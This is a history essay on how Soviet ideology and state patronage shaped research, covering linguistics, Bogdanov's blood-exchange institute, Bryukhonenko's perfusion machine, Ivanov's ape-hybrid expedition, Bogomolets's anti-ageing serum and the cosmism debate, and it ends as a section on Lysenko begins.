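# How state ideologies have steered research: Soviet genetics, cybernetics and life extension, and today's national AI programmes

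## What it means for a state ideology to steer research

Over the past hundred years, several governments have adopted an official worldview and expected scientists to serve it. They have funded research that suited the doctrine, underfunded or banned other work, and told researchers how to describe their results. Soviet officials did this to genetics, linguistics and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and organisms. In National Socialist Germany, some physicists campaigned for an "Aryan" physics. China today requires AI services open to the public to uphold a list of "core socialist values". Historians still disagree about how much doctrine itself caused these choices.

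In August 1948 the Soviet government banned genetics as a Western and "idealist" science. Yet a year later its physicists tested an atomic bomb based on relativity theory and quantum mechanics, Western theories that Soviet critics had also attacked as idealist.

A state ideology is a worldview that a government officially adopts and expects public institutions to serve. In the Soviet Union this was Marxism-Leninism, the Communist Party's doctrine, based on the writings of Karl Marx and Vladimir Lenin. An ideology steers research when it changes which questions and technologies get money, staff and permission.

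In *"Ideologically Correct" Science*, Gordin, Grunden and colleagues (2003) compared countries from revolutionary France to Mao's China, looking for a common sequence in which officials purge unacceptable scientists, recruit acceptable ones, train a new generation in new institutions, and finally obtain research whose content fits the doctrine. They concluded that no state came close to such a total, coordinated programme. In Germany, perhaps 15 per cent of scientists lost their posts in the first year of National Socialist rule, but this was part of a purge of the whole civil service. Advocates of Aryan physics later failed to win control of the discipline because the regime's leaders preferred established physicists who could offer them weapons.

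### What Soviet doctrine asked of scientists

The official Soviet philosophy of nature was dialectical materialism, which held that matter exists independently of any mind, that nature develops through conflict between opposed tendencies, and that science comes steadily closer to the truth. A theory was faulted as idealist if it put mind or abstraction before matter. According to Gordin and colleagues, for nearly all of Soviet history an unwritten rule obliged scientists to accept some of these tenets, or at least not to contradict them openly.

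The tenets were open to interpretation. In a study of Sergei Vavilov, the physicist who was president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences from 1945 to 1951, the historian Kojevnikov (2019) describes a long dispute over modern physics in which both sides called themselves dialectical materialists. Defenders of relativity and quantum mechanics stressed the word "dialectical", while their opponents stressed "materialism".

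Soviet Marxists had also inherited two ideas about science that are hard to reconcile: that it grows out of economic and class interests, and that it gives a true account of nature. They reconciled them by arguing that scholars with progressive interests could reach the truth, while "bourgeois" scholars, who served capitalism, were likely to miss it. The way Soviet Marxists described science changed with foreign policy. In the 1920s and 1930s they divided it by class, but during the war against Germany officials spoke of one international science. During the Cold War, the formula became two worlds with two ideologies in science, as Gerovitch (2001) shows in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*.

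Partisanship (*partiinost'*) meant that science should serve the correct political and social interests, as the Party defined them. In December 1949, at a celebration of Stalin's seventieth birthday, Vavilov called the partisanship of science "the expression of its correctness". This could mean that correct science is automatically partisan, or that partisan science is automatically correct. Officials applied neither reading strictly. They also had a rule from Lenin that left a science's specialist problems to experts and its interpretation to philosophers and politicians. Many disputes were about where specialist problems ended and interpretation began.

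The remaining demand was that science follow a plan. Official theorists expected social needs and Party policy to determine the direction of research, its structure and even the make-up of its workforce (Silva Neto, 2016, *The Cold War and Western Perspectives on Soviet Science*). In return, the Party gave scientists money on an unprecedented scale. The model unit was the state research institute, which had a higher standing than such bodies had in any Western country, according to Graham (1975) in *The Formation of Soviet Research Institutes*. Planners were in a hurry. "We are fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries," Stalin said in a speech quoted by Holloway (2017), and he gave the country ten years to catch up. Scientists had encouraged such hopes. In the 1920s, the physicist Abram Ioffe declared that physics was the basis of socialist technology.

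### The means

The Soviet state did much of its steering through budgets, without ruling on which theories were true. When the Academy of Sciences moved from Leningrad to Moscow in 1934, it received new funds, took over existing institutes and began to distribute state money like a ministry of science. According to Kojevnikov (1998), in *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work*, on 6 March 1946 the Council of Ministers raised research funds and scientists' salaries in every field of scholarship to their highest levels in Soviet history.

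The Party could use appointments to choose who spent the money. In July 1945 the Academy elected Vavilov to the top post in Soviet science by 92 votes out of 94. He was the only candidate, and the members knew that the highest political authority had approved him. A surviving document from the search contains short character notes that the state police supplied to the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee. These notes cover morals and reputation more than ideological orthodoxy. According to them, one academician drank heavily and another seldom saw colleagues because his wife was too stingy. Vavilov's entry recorded that his brother, a geneticist, had died in prison.

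The Party could also approve a theory for a whole discipline. The linguist Nikolai Marr taught that languages start out diverse, mix, and move towards a future unity, passing through stages that match the development of society. His school won control of Soviet linguistics around 1930, and after his death in 1934 his "new doctrine on language" became official. For years his successor tolerated other work as long as the linguists doing it paid ritual respect to Marr. That tolerance ended in the late 1940s. In the summer of 1949 the Ministry of Higher Education ordered a new curriculum, the Academy corrected its institutes' research plans, and Marr's followers made dissenters recant.

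The ministries that ran applied research passed production targets on to scientists. In the 1930s the ministry of arms production criticised the physicist Dmitry Rozhdestvensky, of the Optical Institute in Leningrad, for doing too much fundamental work. After some of his proposals were not accepted, he moved his laboratory to Leningrad University.

Censorship was uneven. In the summer of 1946 newspapers attacked the Academy's economists and lawyers for viewing Britain and the United States too favourably. An issue of the Academy's journal then came out late, apparently because of the attacks, and its tone was stricter. But when the minister of higher education proposed in 1948 to remove a number of biology books from public libraries, the Secretariat of the Party's Central Committee refused.

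In May 1946 theoretical physicists asked the Academy for more exchanges and conferences with colleagues abroad, but isolation from foreign science soon returned. Early in 1947 the government made an example of two medical researchers, Nina Kliueva and Grigory Roskin, for trying to publish their book in America. It treated the attempt as trade in state secrets, and the Central Committee had the health ministry elect a "court of honour" to punish unpatriotic conduct. Vavilov then told the Academy that it was unpatriotic to give a possible enemy any valuable scientific information. Doctrine and military secrecy were both reasons for isolation, and we cannot tell from this case alone which mattered more.

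### Goals, theory and public language

Ideology can act on research at three points, and the consequences differ a good deal.

A doctrine on goals sets out what research is for. In February 1946 Stalin told Soviet scientists to catch up with foreign science and surpass it in the near future. Such an instruction redirects money and staff but does not dictate which theories are true.

A doctrine on theory limits the explanations scientists may use. Relativistic cosmology, which uses Einstein's equations to study the universe as a whole, allows the universe to be finite. Soviet philosophers found no acceptable interpretation of that possibility, and Kojevnikov notes that in this case their failure led to the rejection of the theory itself.

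A doctrine on public language governs how scientists must describe their results. In a draft speech of 1949, Sergei Vavilov criticised physicists for using "spontaneous" and "annihilation", terms he considered philosophically incorrect, which suggest events without causes and matter that vanishes. Physicists could comply without changing their equations. Gordin and colleagues use the phrase "protective coloration" for the related habit of describing ordinary research in official phrases, for safety or advancement.

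Scientists under attack often tried to shift the dispute from theory to language. Gerovitch describes how they divided a Western theory into an objective core, which they kept, and a philosophical shell, which they loudly denounced. Lysenko's followers in biology instead treated a rival theory as entirely ideological.

### Rival explanations

An official who cites doctrine may have chosen for another reason, and three other reasons come up again and again.

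Practical need is the simplest explanation for why a state backs particular research. A government short of grain or machinery backs whoever promises to supply them. If need drove the choice, support should go to researchers who produce results, or at least make believable promises, and should fade when the results fail to come.

Patronage and career rivalry may explain a choice that looks doctrinal from outside. Scientific patronage predated the Soviet state. Georgy Chelpanov's Institute of Experimental Psychology relied on private patrons before 1917 and found new ones among state agencies afterwards, as Spinuzzi (2017) records in reading notes on Nikolai Krementsov's history of Stalinist science. Career rivalry played a part in physiology. In 1950 Yuri Zhdanov, the Party official in charge of science, wanted to end Leon Orbeli's control over the institutes of the late Ivan Pavlov, and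 other pupils of Pavlov wanted a share of that control. The organisers needed a high principle to justify the move against Orbeli, and they chose strict faithfulness to Pavlov's teaching, which was not part of Marxism-Leninism. Their campaign created a new monopoly.

Military competition is the usual explanation for the contrast between genetics and work on the bomb. Krementsov holds that physics escaped because it mattered more to the Cold War. Kojevnikov gives more weight to the physicists' skill, or luck, in Party politics, and the historian Paul Josephson gives more to the arbitrariness of Stalin's rule. Gerovitch, who presents all three views, thinks the bomb may have been decisive.

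### Evidence that can separate them

Archival evidence comes first because Stalin's government publicly presented every major decision as a matter of high principle, whatever the real reason. Internal files can correct this, and they can also cast doubt on stories told by the people involved. Physicists long said that their scientific chief had saved them from a purge by warning that it would delay the bomb, but Kojevnikov, working in the Party archives, reports no document that supports this. He may still have given the warning in conversation, since Stalin's circle settled many matters by talking.

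Comparing similar fields is a stronger test, and biology and linguistics are closely matched. Each had an international theory and a home-grown rival that claimed to be Marxist. Stalin ruled on both within two years, and in biology he backed the home-grown theory. Followers of Marr, whose theory was the home-grown one in linguistics, expected the same until April 1950, when the leaders of Soviet Georgia introduced Stalin to Arnold Chikobava, a Georgian linguist who had called Marr's doctrine racist and anti-Marxist. Stalin commissioned an article from him for the Party newspaper *Pravda*. Weeks of published debate followed, and on 20 June Stalin wrote that language was not a class phenomenon. Marr's heirs lost their directorships, and comparative Indo-European linguistics, the approach accepted abroad, returned.

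If doctrine alone had decided the outcome, the two fields should have gone the same way. But doctrine had changed. By the 1940s national themes had replaced class at the centre of Soviet ideology, so a theory built on class had less protection than it would have had in 1930. Chance still played a large part, because nobody could predict which of the thousands of letters and visitors would reach Stalin.

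Timing is the third kind of evidence. *Toward a Post-Cold War Historiography* (Kojevnikov, 2020) lists the official positions on heredity. Around 1930 Soviet Marxists ruled that Lamarckism, the belief that organisms pass on traits acquired during life, was ideologically wrong, which favoured genetics. By 1948 they had chosen a version of Lamarckism over genetics. After 1964 they accepted molecular biology. Marxism-Leninism was the state doctrine throughout, so it cannot by itself explain three different positions. But the emphasis within the doctrine did change, and a historian has to date those shifts as closely as the decisions.

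### Two views among historians

Western scholars in the early Cold War mostly saw ideology as something the state imposed on scientists. Silva Neto links this view to the "totalitarian" school of Soviet studies, which looked at the country from the top down, and to the argument of Robert Merton and Karl Popper that science and democracy support each other. Alexander Vucinich later wrote of a "triumph of ideology" over science. But the top-down view had already begun to weaken in the 1950s, when a Harvard team with a million dollars from the US Air Force interviewed Soviet refugees and concluded that the regime had wide, if not deep, support.

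The other view, which Mark Adams takes, treats ideology as a flexible language in which the Party, government and scientists negotiated. Krementsov's *Stalinist Science* describes a symbiosis between bureaucrats and scientists that made control more frightening than outside critics had feared, but also gave some scientists elaborate ways to exploit it.

Kojevnikov goes furthest, arguing that ideology more often justified outcomes after the event than caused them. The Party counted five great ideological successes in scholarship between 1947 and 1951, in philosophy, biology, linguistics, physiology and political economy, and he finds no consistent doctrine in their outcomes. The five cases shared rituals from Party life, in which subordinates criticised a superior, the superior confessed his errors, and a higher official refereed. At the first of these meetings, in June 1947, nearly fifty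 philosophers attacked a textbook by Georgii Aleksandrov, the Party's head of propaganda, and had to guess what Stalin disliked about it. Scholars in other fields then learned to translate their existing quarrels over posts, institutes and theories into political terms and to appeal to politicians as judges.

Kojevnikov and Krementsov also disagree with each other. Kojevnikov objects that Krementsov still reads the whole campaign as a drive for complete Party control and generalises from biology. David Joravsky, an earlier historian of the Lysenko affair, complained that Kojevnikov's account of rituals leaves too little room for scientists who protested on principle and for real changes of policy. Pollock (2009), in *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again*, offers some support for Joravsky's point about policy. He finds harsh criticism of Lysenko inside the Central Committee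 during Stalin's last years and links it to a shift in doctrine from partisanship towards scientific truthfulness.

The bargaining view better explains who won, since opposing sides used the same vocabulary, but it explains less well what happened to the losers. Party disputes had to end in a single resolution, after which further argument counted as disloyal. Kojevnikov traces this to a belief in one truth that Stalin's officials shared with most of the quarrelling scholars. Marr's opponents had to recant in 1949, and his followers had to recant a year later.

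## Cosmism, Bolshevik science and the search for longer life, 1900s–1946

In the 1920s the Soviet government founded an institute for blood transfusion, whose director hoped that people could delay old age by sharing blood. It also sent a zoologist to Africa to try to cross apes with humans. Some later writers trace such work to cosmism, a loose family of Russian ideas holding that humanity should conquer death and settle space. If they are right, ideas from outside Marxism helped to steer Soviet medicine.

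### Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) was a Moscow librarian and a devout Orthodox Christian. He blamed hunger, disease and war on humanity's failure to control nature, and considered death the worst consequence of that failure. His remedy, which he called the "common task", was for all nations and classes to unite and bring back to life everyone who had ever died.

He meant this literally and expected science to do it. People would first learn to regulate nature. Armies would give up war and use their explosives to bring rain. Scientists would then gather the scattered particles of dead bodies and reassemble them. Each generation would restore its own parents, who would restore theirs, back to the first human beings. The earth could not feed so many people, so they would settle other planets. Fedorov presented this work as a duty that children owe their parents. He disliked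 theories of progress because in them later generations gain happiness at the expense of earlier ones. After his death, followers published his writings as *The Philosophy of the Common Task* in 1906 and 1913, printing only 480 copies of the first volume.

Fedorov's task was religious and aimed to resurrect the dead, so Bolsheviks could hardly adopt it unchanged. But they too expected organised labour and science to master nature, so the two programmes look similar in outline.

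Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a provincial schoolteacher famous for his theory of rocket flight, also set out a philosophy in pamphlets that he printed at his own expense. He believed that every atom can feel, though an atom in a stone feels almost nothing and one in a brain feels a great deal. In his view, atoms never perish, so after a person's death they wait, without any sense of time, until they become part of another living thing. He therefore did not consider death a great evil and saw no need to resurrect the dead. He worried that atoms might become part of a suffering creature. He wanted advanced beings to spread through space and painlessly end imperfect forms of life by stopping them from reproducing.

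Tsiolkovsky and Fedorov met in the 1870s, when the young Tsiolkovsky studied in the Moscow library where Fedorov worked. He later remembered Fedorov's kindness, but he credited the novels of Jules Verne with first interesting him in space travel. The Soviet government gave Tsiolkovsky a pension in 1921 and later honoured him for his work on rockets, which the military would eventually develop for its own purposes, but it showed little interest in his ideas about atoms.

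### Bogdanov's collectivism of the body

Alexander Bogdanov (1873–1928) came closer to power than either of them. He trained as a doctor, joined the Bolsheviks in 1903 and for several years had more influence in the party than anyone except Lenin. The two then quarrelled over philosophy. Bogdanov drew on the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach, who held that people know the world only through experience, and Lenin attacked him for trying to reconcile Marxism with Mach's "idealist" views (Adams, 1989, in *Red Star*). The Bolsheviks expelled him in 1909.

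By then Bogdanov had published *Red Star* (1908), a novel about a Russian revolutionary who travels to Mars and finds a communist society. The Martians have abolished private wealth, and older and younger Martians regularly exchange blood, which prolongs their lives and evens out differences in strength. In her book on Russian immortalism, summarised in RealClearBooks' *The Strange Pursuit of Immortality in Russia*, the anthropologist Anya Bernstein reads this as a communism of blood, in which everyone receives an equal share of society's health.

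Bogdanov called the idea "physiological collectivism". Cosmonaut's *Economic Circulations* (2020) defines it as increasing the viability of individual organisms through regular blood exchanges. According to Sergeeva's *Physiological collectivism* (2021), the Revolution had convinced Bogdanov that people from different classes would not unite until they thought alike, and exchanging blood offered a way to unite them biologically. His model was conjugation, in which single-celled organisms pair up and exchange material. He also hoped that exchanges would pass experience from one generation to the next, and he drew support from Soviet biologists who believed that organisms inherit acquired characteristics.

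Bogdanov gave his medical argument in *Essays in Tektology* (1922). Tektology was his proposed universal science of organisation, which looked for principles common to all systems and anticipated later systems theory. According to the British magazine New Humanist, he reasoned that doctors had treated old age one symptom at a time, but ageing affects the whole body, so the treatment had to as well. Blood reaches every organ, and he believed that each person's blood acquires strengths and weaknesses over a lifetime. Two people who exchanged blood could each make up what the other lacked, so the transfer had to go both ways at once.

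One objection is that old blood might age the young partner. Bogdanov replied that a young body assimilates and transforms what it receives so well that it would overcome the harmful parts and keep the older person's immunity. This was the weakest step in his argument, because he assumed that the benefits would last and the harm would not. Transfused red cells survive for about four months at most, and antibodies received from another person also fade. He admitted that exchanges could transmit disease.

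### How the institute came to be founded

Bogdanov began secret blood exchanges among his friends in 1923, according to Howell's (2011) review of Nikolai Krementsov's book *A Martian Stranded on Earth*. Three doctors worked with him, at first in private homes and from 1924 at a private hospital. The participants included his wife, several students and one of Lenin's sisters.

In 1925 Bogdanov submitted a plan for an institute to the People's Commissariat for Health, the health ministry, and the Party's Central Committee approved it. On 26 February 1926 the Council of Labour and Defence, which coordinated the economy and military supply, decided to create the institute, and Valerian Kuibyshev signed the decision. In March the health commissar, Nikolai Semashko, issued the order that set it up and made Bogdanov its director. These dates come from *Alexander A. Bogdanov*, a biography published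 by the National Medical Research Center for Hematology, the institute's present-day successor. Historians generally regard the institute as the first research institute in the world devoted to blood transfusion.

The institute was founded to study exchange transfusions, find out how transfusion helped in various diseases, produce standard sera for identifying blood groups, build equipment, train doctors and recruit donors. These tasks indicate what officials wanted from it, since a government that had just fought a civil war had obvious uses for all of them, whether or not transfusions lengthened life.

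Some leaders may have had a more personal interest. In a comment on Krementsov's book, carried by Chicago Reference, the historian Loren Graham writes that transfusion became a remedy for the "Soviet exhaustion" of party leaders. Many of them had come out of prison, exile and war in poor health.

Burton (2013), another reviewer of Krementsov, calls Bogdanov's appointment a happy coincidence, but thinks the presence of an eminent Bolshevik was decisive for transfusion research just as Soviet medicine was moving towards large institutes.

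Strict doctrine would have counted against Bogdanov, because Lenin had called him an idealist in a book that every Soviet philosopher had to respect. Bogdanov also never rejoined the party. Yet the Central Committee approved his institute in 1926, two years after Lenin's death. At that time, a man whose philosophy the party rejected could still get state money for a useful project if he knew the right people.

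### The exchanges

In an exchange, doctors drew blood from two people, usually one older and one younger, and gave each the other's blood in the same session. Bogdanov took part in eleven exchanges without serious harm. In five of them he received 900 millilitres, nearly a fifth of an adult's blood.

The institute performed its first successful transfusion in May 1926 and had carried out about 400 by April 1928. That total includes ordinary transfusions for the sick, so the number of exchanges must have been smaller.

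According to bheater's newsletter essay *This cruel planet is my home from now on*, which draws on Krementsov, Bogdanov reported better eyesight after his transfusions and was said to look seven to ten years younger. But he had no comparison group of similar people who rested, received attention and hoped to improve without being given blood. He and his friends judged the results by how they felt and looked, knowing who had been treated. Burton describes his research as flawed and superficial, and Krementsov concedes that Bogdanov failed as a transfusion scientist.

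In March 1928 Bogdanov, who was 54, made his twelfth blood exchange, swapping nearly a litre with Lev Koldomasov, a 21-year-old student with tuberculosis and malaria. Bogdanov had chosen him because he was ill, hoping that his own immunity would help the young man. Three hours later Bogdanov had a severe reaction, and by the evening he had fever, vomiting and pain throughout his body. He refused treatment and wrote down his symptoms. On 7 April he died of kidney and liver failure. Koldomasov recovered and lived until the 1980s.

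Accounts differ on the cause of death. Bheater blames the student's malaria and tuberculosis, while Howell gives acute haemolysis, the rapid destruction of red blood cells. The haematology centre says the cause is unclear and that an official investigation never reported its results. Haemolysis fits the timing better, since malaria usually takes a week or more to cause symptoms and tuberculosis takes much longer. Haemolysis can also cause kidney failure. People who receive blood repeatedly may form antibodies against red cell features that doctors could not test for in 1928, so the eleven earlier exchanges may have made the last one more dangerous.

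Koldomasov's recovery is not evidence for the method either. Some patients with tuberculosis and malaria recover without a transfusion, and nobody knows whether he would have recovered without one.

### The institute after Bogdanov

The next director, until 1931, was the physiologist Alexander Bogomolets (Oleksandr in Ukrainian). Under him and his successors, the institute turned to the practical problems on its founding list, above all how to store blood.

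Soviet doctors were early to work on preserving blood. In *The Role of Soviet Investigators in the Development of the Blood Bank*, Charles Drew, the American surgeon who organised blood collection for Britain in 1940, traced the first use of the term "conserved blood" in its modern sense to a 1928 paper by D. N. Belenky of Moscow. Drew credited others who had preserved blood earlier, but he thought Belenky's paper began a new era. In 1930 Belenky carried out the first transfusion of preserved blood in the Soviet Union. According to the National Medical Research Center for Hematology, the institute then developed glucose and citrate solutions that kept blood usable for two weeks.

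The institute also tried blood from corpses. A living donor could give 350 to 450 millilitres at a time, while a corpse could supply three or four litres. The surgeon Sergei Spasokukotsky promoted the method. Staff avoided the plain term for blood from corpses to avoid frightening patients.

By its tenth anniversary, the institute had 50 departments and 514 branches, and had performed 22,000 transfusions in the previous year. A 1936 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, adds that it had trained 16,000 doctors and that the public respected donors for their "comradely service". According to the National Medical Research Center for Hematology, the Soviet blood service provided more than 7 million transfusions during the war against Germany. In 1944 the government awarded the institute the Order of Lenin.

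Bogdanov's exchanges had little part in this growth. The state kept the donors, equipment and training that he had helped to establish but dropped the theory that had drawn him to blood, as we would expect if officials valued the institute for practical reasons. Some of his vocabulary survived. He had called transfusion a "comradely exchange of life", and the press still praised donors in similar terms in 1936, although they received no blood in return.

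### Rejuvenation operations and severed heads

Bogdanov was one of many people seeking rejuvenation in the 1920s. In Vienna, Eugen Steinach tied off the duct that carries sperm, expecting the testicle to make more hormones. In Paris, the Russian-born surgeon Serge Voronoff grafted slices of ape testicle into men. Soviet surgeons tried similar operations, and in 1923 and 1924 the biologist Nikolai Koltsov edited two collections of articles on rejuvenation. Etkind, in *Beyond eugenics* (2008), notes that such treatments were fashionable among the Bolshevik elite. The treatments had no lasting effect on ageing.

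Caratozzolo's *Some pioneering transplants in early 20th century Russian science fiction* traces how Mikhail Bulgakov, Aleksey Tolstoy and Alexander Belyaev wrote about surgical rejuvenation and transplants between animals and humans. In Bulgakov's *Heart of a Dog*, a fashionable Moscow surgeon who rejuvenates rich patients puts human glands into a stray dog, which becomes a coarse and ambitious minor official. Belyaev wrote about a scientist's severed head that an assistant keeps alive.

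The severed heads had a real counterpart in the work of Sergei Bryukhonenko, a physiologist who wanted to study organs by keeping them working outside the body. In May 1925 he showed a congress of Russian pathologists a machine that kept a dog's severed head alive. Two electric pumps moved blood from the head to a glass chamber, which warmed it and added oxygen, and back again. Salon (2013) describes three years of work on this "autojektor" in a cramped and poorly equipped laboratory, which suggests that the state was not yet funding him generously.

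In 1926 Bryukhonenko stopped a dog's heart and kept its blood circulating by machine for two hours. *Evolution of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*, a medical history, calls this the first documented case of a machine maintaining circulation through a whole body. Between 1926 and 1937 the surgeon Nikolai Terebinsky used the device in experimental open-heart operations on animals. Bryukhonenko later headed a laboratory at the transfusion institute, where he proposed drawing blood directly from the hearts of corpses.

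The 1940 Soviet film *Experiments in the Revival of Organisms* shows a dog drained of blood and then revived with Sergei Brukhonenko's machine. To viewers who expected science to defeat death, this looked like resurrection. Surgeons had a narrower use for the machine, keeping blood circulating during operations, and today's heart-lung machines work on the same general principle.

### Ivanov's expedition

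Ilya Ivanov, the leading specialist in the artificial insemination of farm animals, suggested to a congress of zoologists in Austria in 1910 that the technique might produce a hybrid of human and ape. The German scientist Hans Friedenthal had already proposed that the two might interbreed, after finding in 1900 that their blood was unexpectedly similar.

Ivanov's first institutional offer came in 1924, when the Pasteur Institute in Paris offered him free use of its chimpanzee station in French Guinea, but no money for travel. After several refusals he obtained $10,000 from the Soviet government's Financial Commission, and the Academy of Sciences approved the project. Eric Michael Johnson, who recounts this in Scientific American's *Scientific Ethics and Stalin's Ape-Man Superwarriors*, thinks Ivanov's scientific reputation made the approval possible. Nikolai Gorbunov, a former secretary to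 Lenin, helped to secure the funds, according to Roads & Kingdoms' *A Dream of Soviet Ape Men*.

Ivanov reached Guinea in March 1926. The station had bought about 700 chimpanzees since 1923, and more than half had died before staff could ship them to Paris. The chimpanzees he found there were too young to breed. He inseminated three females with human sperm, and none became pregnant. He then planned to inseminate African women in a local hospital with chimpanzee sperm, without telling them, but the colonial governor refused to allow it.

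When the Academy of Sciences learned of the plan, it condemned Ivanov and ended its support, partly because the affair could make Africans distrust Russian expeditions. He found another sponsor in the Society of Materialist Biologists, which agreed to fund experiments at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, where he had brought apes from Guinea. He wanted to use women volunteers in these experiments. No hybrid resulted. On 13 December 1930 the secret police arrested him for allegedly organising a counter-revolutionary group among agricultural specialists. The government exiled him to Kazakhstan, where he died two years later. The man who had accused him of sabotage took over his laboratory.

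Creationist writers later claimed that Stalin had ordered the project to breed an army of ape-men. Johnson finds no evidence for this in the study they relied on, Rossiianov's *Beyond Species* (2003). Rossiianov instead considers the project important as the beginning of organised primate research in the Soviet Union.

Why the government paid is harder to establish. Etkind considers three motives. A hybrid would have supported Bolshevik propaganda against religion by showing how close humans are to apes. The expedition would bring back apes for rejuvenation operations even if it produced no hybrid. Success could also have opened a scientific way to create the "New Socialist Man". Elhuyar, a Basque science publisher, reports that Ivanov himself used the first argument, presenting the experiment to the government in 1924 as a blow to religion. But he had proposed the idea before the Soviet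 government existed, and his pitch shows what he thought officials wanted to hear.

### Bogomolets and the serum against ageing

Bogomolets had the strongest state support of all the researchers in this field. He was president of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences from 1930 until his death in 1946, while also directing its institutes of experimental biology and of clinical physiology, according to the National Medical Research Center for Hematology's *Aleksandr Aleksandrovich Bogomolets*.

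Bogomolets believed that people age as their connective tissue, which supports and links the organs, deteriorates. Most physiologists regarded this tissue as packing, but he thought it also controlled how cells receive nourishment and how the body resists disease. He therefore looked for a way to stimulate it.

Bogomolets injected animals with cells from the spleen and bone marrow of human corpses. The animals formed antibodies against those cells, and he collected their serum, the clear part of the blood. A large dose would damage human connective tissue, but he expected a very small one to stimulate it. He named the product antireticular cytotoxic serum. A similar idea was already current at the transfusion institute. According to the medical history *Alexander Bogdanov*, Bogdanov had regarded transfusion as a stimulant for the body as well as a replacement for lost blood. Bogomolets also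 lectured on the stimulating effect of transfused blood.

On 17–19 December 1938 he held a conference in Kiev on the origins of ageing and how to prevent it from coming too early. It was one of the first national conferences on ageing anywhere. *From Kyiv to Vienna*, a history of Soviet research on ageing, finds that the conference's contents largely matched those of a 1937 conference at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Participants built on the work of Ilya Mechnikov, a Kharkov-born biologist who had studied ageing in Paris, and hoped to make Soviet Ukraine a centre for the subject.

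Bogomolets argued that people could live to 150. The government gave him a Stalin Prize in 1941 and made him a Hero of Socialist Labour in 1944. During the war Soviet doctors used the serum on wounds and fractures and reported faster healing. But soldiers heal at very different rates, and only a trial comparing similar patients with and without the serum could have shown that it helped. American researchers tested their own versions on arthritis patients in the mid-1940s, with little success. The serum never became a standard treatment for ageing or anything else. Bogomolets died in July 1946 at the age of 65.

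*From Kyiv to Vienna* calls Bogomolets's serum "somewhat over-hyped", but his organising work outlasted it. A state Institute of Gerontology opened in Kiev in 1958, and by then officials had a demographic reason to fund one. *Age matters*, a history of late Soviet medicine for older people, records that the number of Soviet citizens over 60 grew from 13 million in 1939 to 21 million in 1959. Official enthusiasm for doubtful biology also continued after Bogomolets. In 1950 the academies celebrated the experiments of Olga Lepeshinskaya, who claimed to have seen cells arise from non-living matter.

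### Was there a cosmist movement?

Writers who link cosmism to Bolshevik science usually begin with Bogdanov. Michel Eltchaninoff's *Lenin Walked on the Moon*, which New Humanist draws on, places his blood exchanges within cosmism. The art theorist Boris Groys included Bogdanov in the anthology *Russian Cosmism*, where an introduction to one of the texts describes him as a cosmist who thought humans had a duty to cure death.

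In Bogdanov's 1912 story *Immortality Day*, a chemist named Fride has discovered a formula that keeps people young for ever. After a thousand years he has mastered every science and art, has about fifty children whom he hardly knows, and finds that everything repeats itself. "Eternal life is an unbearable torture," he tells his descendants. One of them suggests renewing his brain cells, but Fride objects that the person who woke up would be somebody else, and he decides to kill himself. Fride's opinion need not be Bogdanov's, and Bogdanov certainly wanted people to live longer. But it is hard to imagine Fedorov, who thought death was the worst of evils, writing this story.

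Evidence of direct influence is thin. The best support comes from Sergeeva, who names Fedorov as one of the thinkers behind Bogdanov's exchange method, alongside Mach, the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the mystic Rudolf Steiner. But her claim concerns the origin of Bogdanov's ideas and cannot explain why the Central Committee approved an institute whose main tasks were blood groups, equipment and donors.

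The Biocosmists, a small circle of anarchist poets and pamphleteers, did use such a name at the time. In 1921 and 1922 they demanded immortality and freedom of movement in space as basic human rights. They had no laboratory, and no known decision to fund research depended on them.

The other researchers' connection to Fedorov rests on resemblance, since each worked on the boundaries of life. Their work can be explained without him. Ivanov wanted to test a hypothesis of Friedenthal's, Bryukhonenko wanted to study isolated organs, and Bogomolets worked in a line of research that went back to Mechnikov.

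The German historian Michael Hagemeister argues that "Russian cosmism" was largely assembled from the 1970s on, when Soviet intellectuals presented Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and others, who had disagreed about a great deal, as one national tradition. On this view, calling Bogdanov a cosmist reflects late Soviet ideas more than those of 1926. The argument rules out an organised cosmist movement that could have lobbied for money, but individuals may still have read and borrowed from Fedorov, which has to be checked person by person.

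Groys instead considers what the ideas imply. He argues that a state that takes responsibility for its people's lives should, to be consistent, promise them immortality and even bring back those who died before the promise was made. This may be a good reading of what Fedorov and Bogdanov have in common, but it would be equally good if neither had heard of the other, so it cannot show why an official signed a decree.

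Krementsov looks at laboratories, popular fiction and the officials who controlled money. In *Revolutionary Experiments*, his later book on the Bolshevik quest for immortality, he treats science as a cultural resource that various interest groups used for their own ends, according to the Munk School's *Revolutionary Experiments*. Researchers reported that organs could survive outside the body, journalists and novelists made the reports exciting, and doctors then found officials readier to listen. This account explains the timing well, because the scientific advances were recent and the new state was setting up many kinds of institutes in the same years.

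A comparison with other countries supports him. In the introduction to *A History of Life-Extensionism in the Twentieth Century*, Stambler finds people seeking radically longer lives in France, Germany, Austria, Romania, Switzerland, Britain and the United States as well as Russia. Most of them had no contact with Fedorov's ideas. Stambler concludes that the pursuit of long life adapts to whatever ideology prevails in a state. Bogdanov's version was communal, with comrades sharing blood, whereas Steinach and Voronoff treated individual patients for a fee. Soviet ideology therefore shaped the reasons people gave for the research more clearly than it shaped their choice of research.

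Bogdanov may in turn have influenced official doctrine. He wanted a practical "proletarian science" that ordinary people could understand. Krementsov sees this as a source of the demand for useful results under Stalin, and Burton even calls Stalinist science "Bogdanovite". Howell agrees that the idea appealed to Stalin and affected Soviet science policy for decades. But Burton adds that Stalin's officials never acknowledged the debt, and they had other reasons to want practical results. As with most of the links between Fedorov and the laboratories, the evidence for this influence is mainly a resemblance between ideas.

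## How Lysenko won state support, 1927–1947

Plant breeding received far more Soviet money in the 1920s than blood exchange or rejuvenation did. The government wanted crops that would end the country's recurrent famines and expected geneticists to supply them. Genetics, the study of how living things inherit traits, was a young science. Gregor Mendel had shown in the 1860s that traits pass to offspring in regular proportions, and Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory in New York had shown that genes, the units of heredity, lie on chromosomes inside the cell. Breeders could use this knowledge to choose which plants to cross and roughly predict the results.

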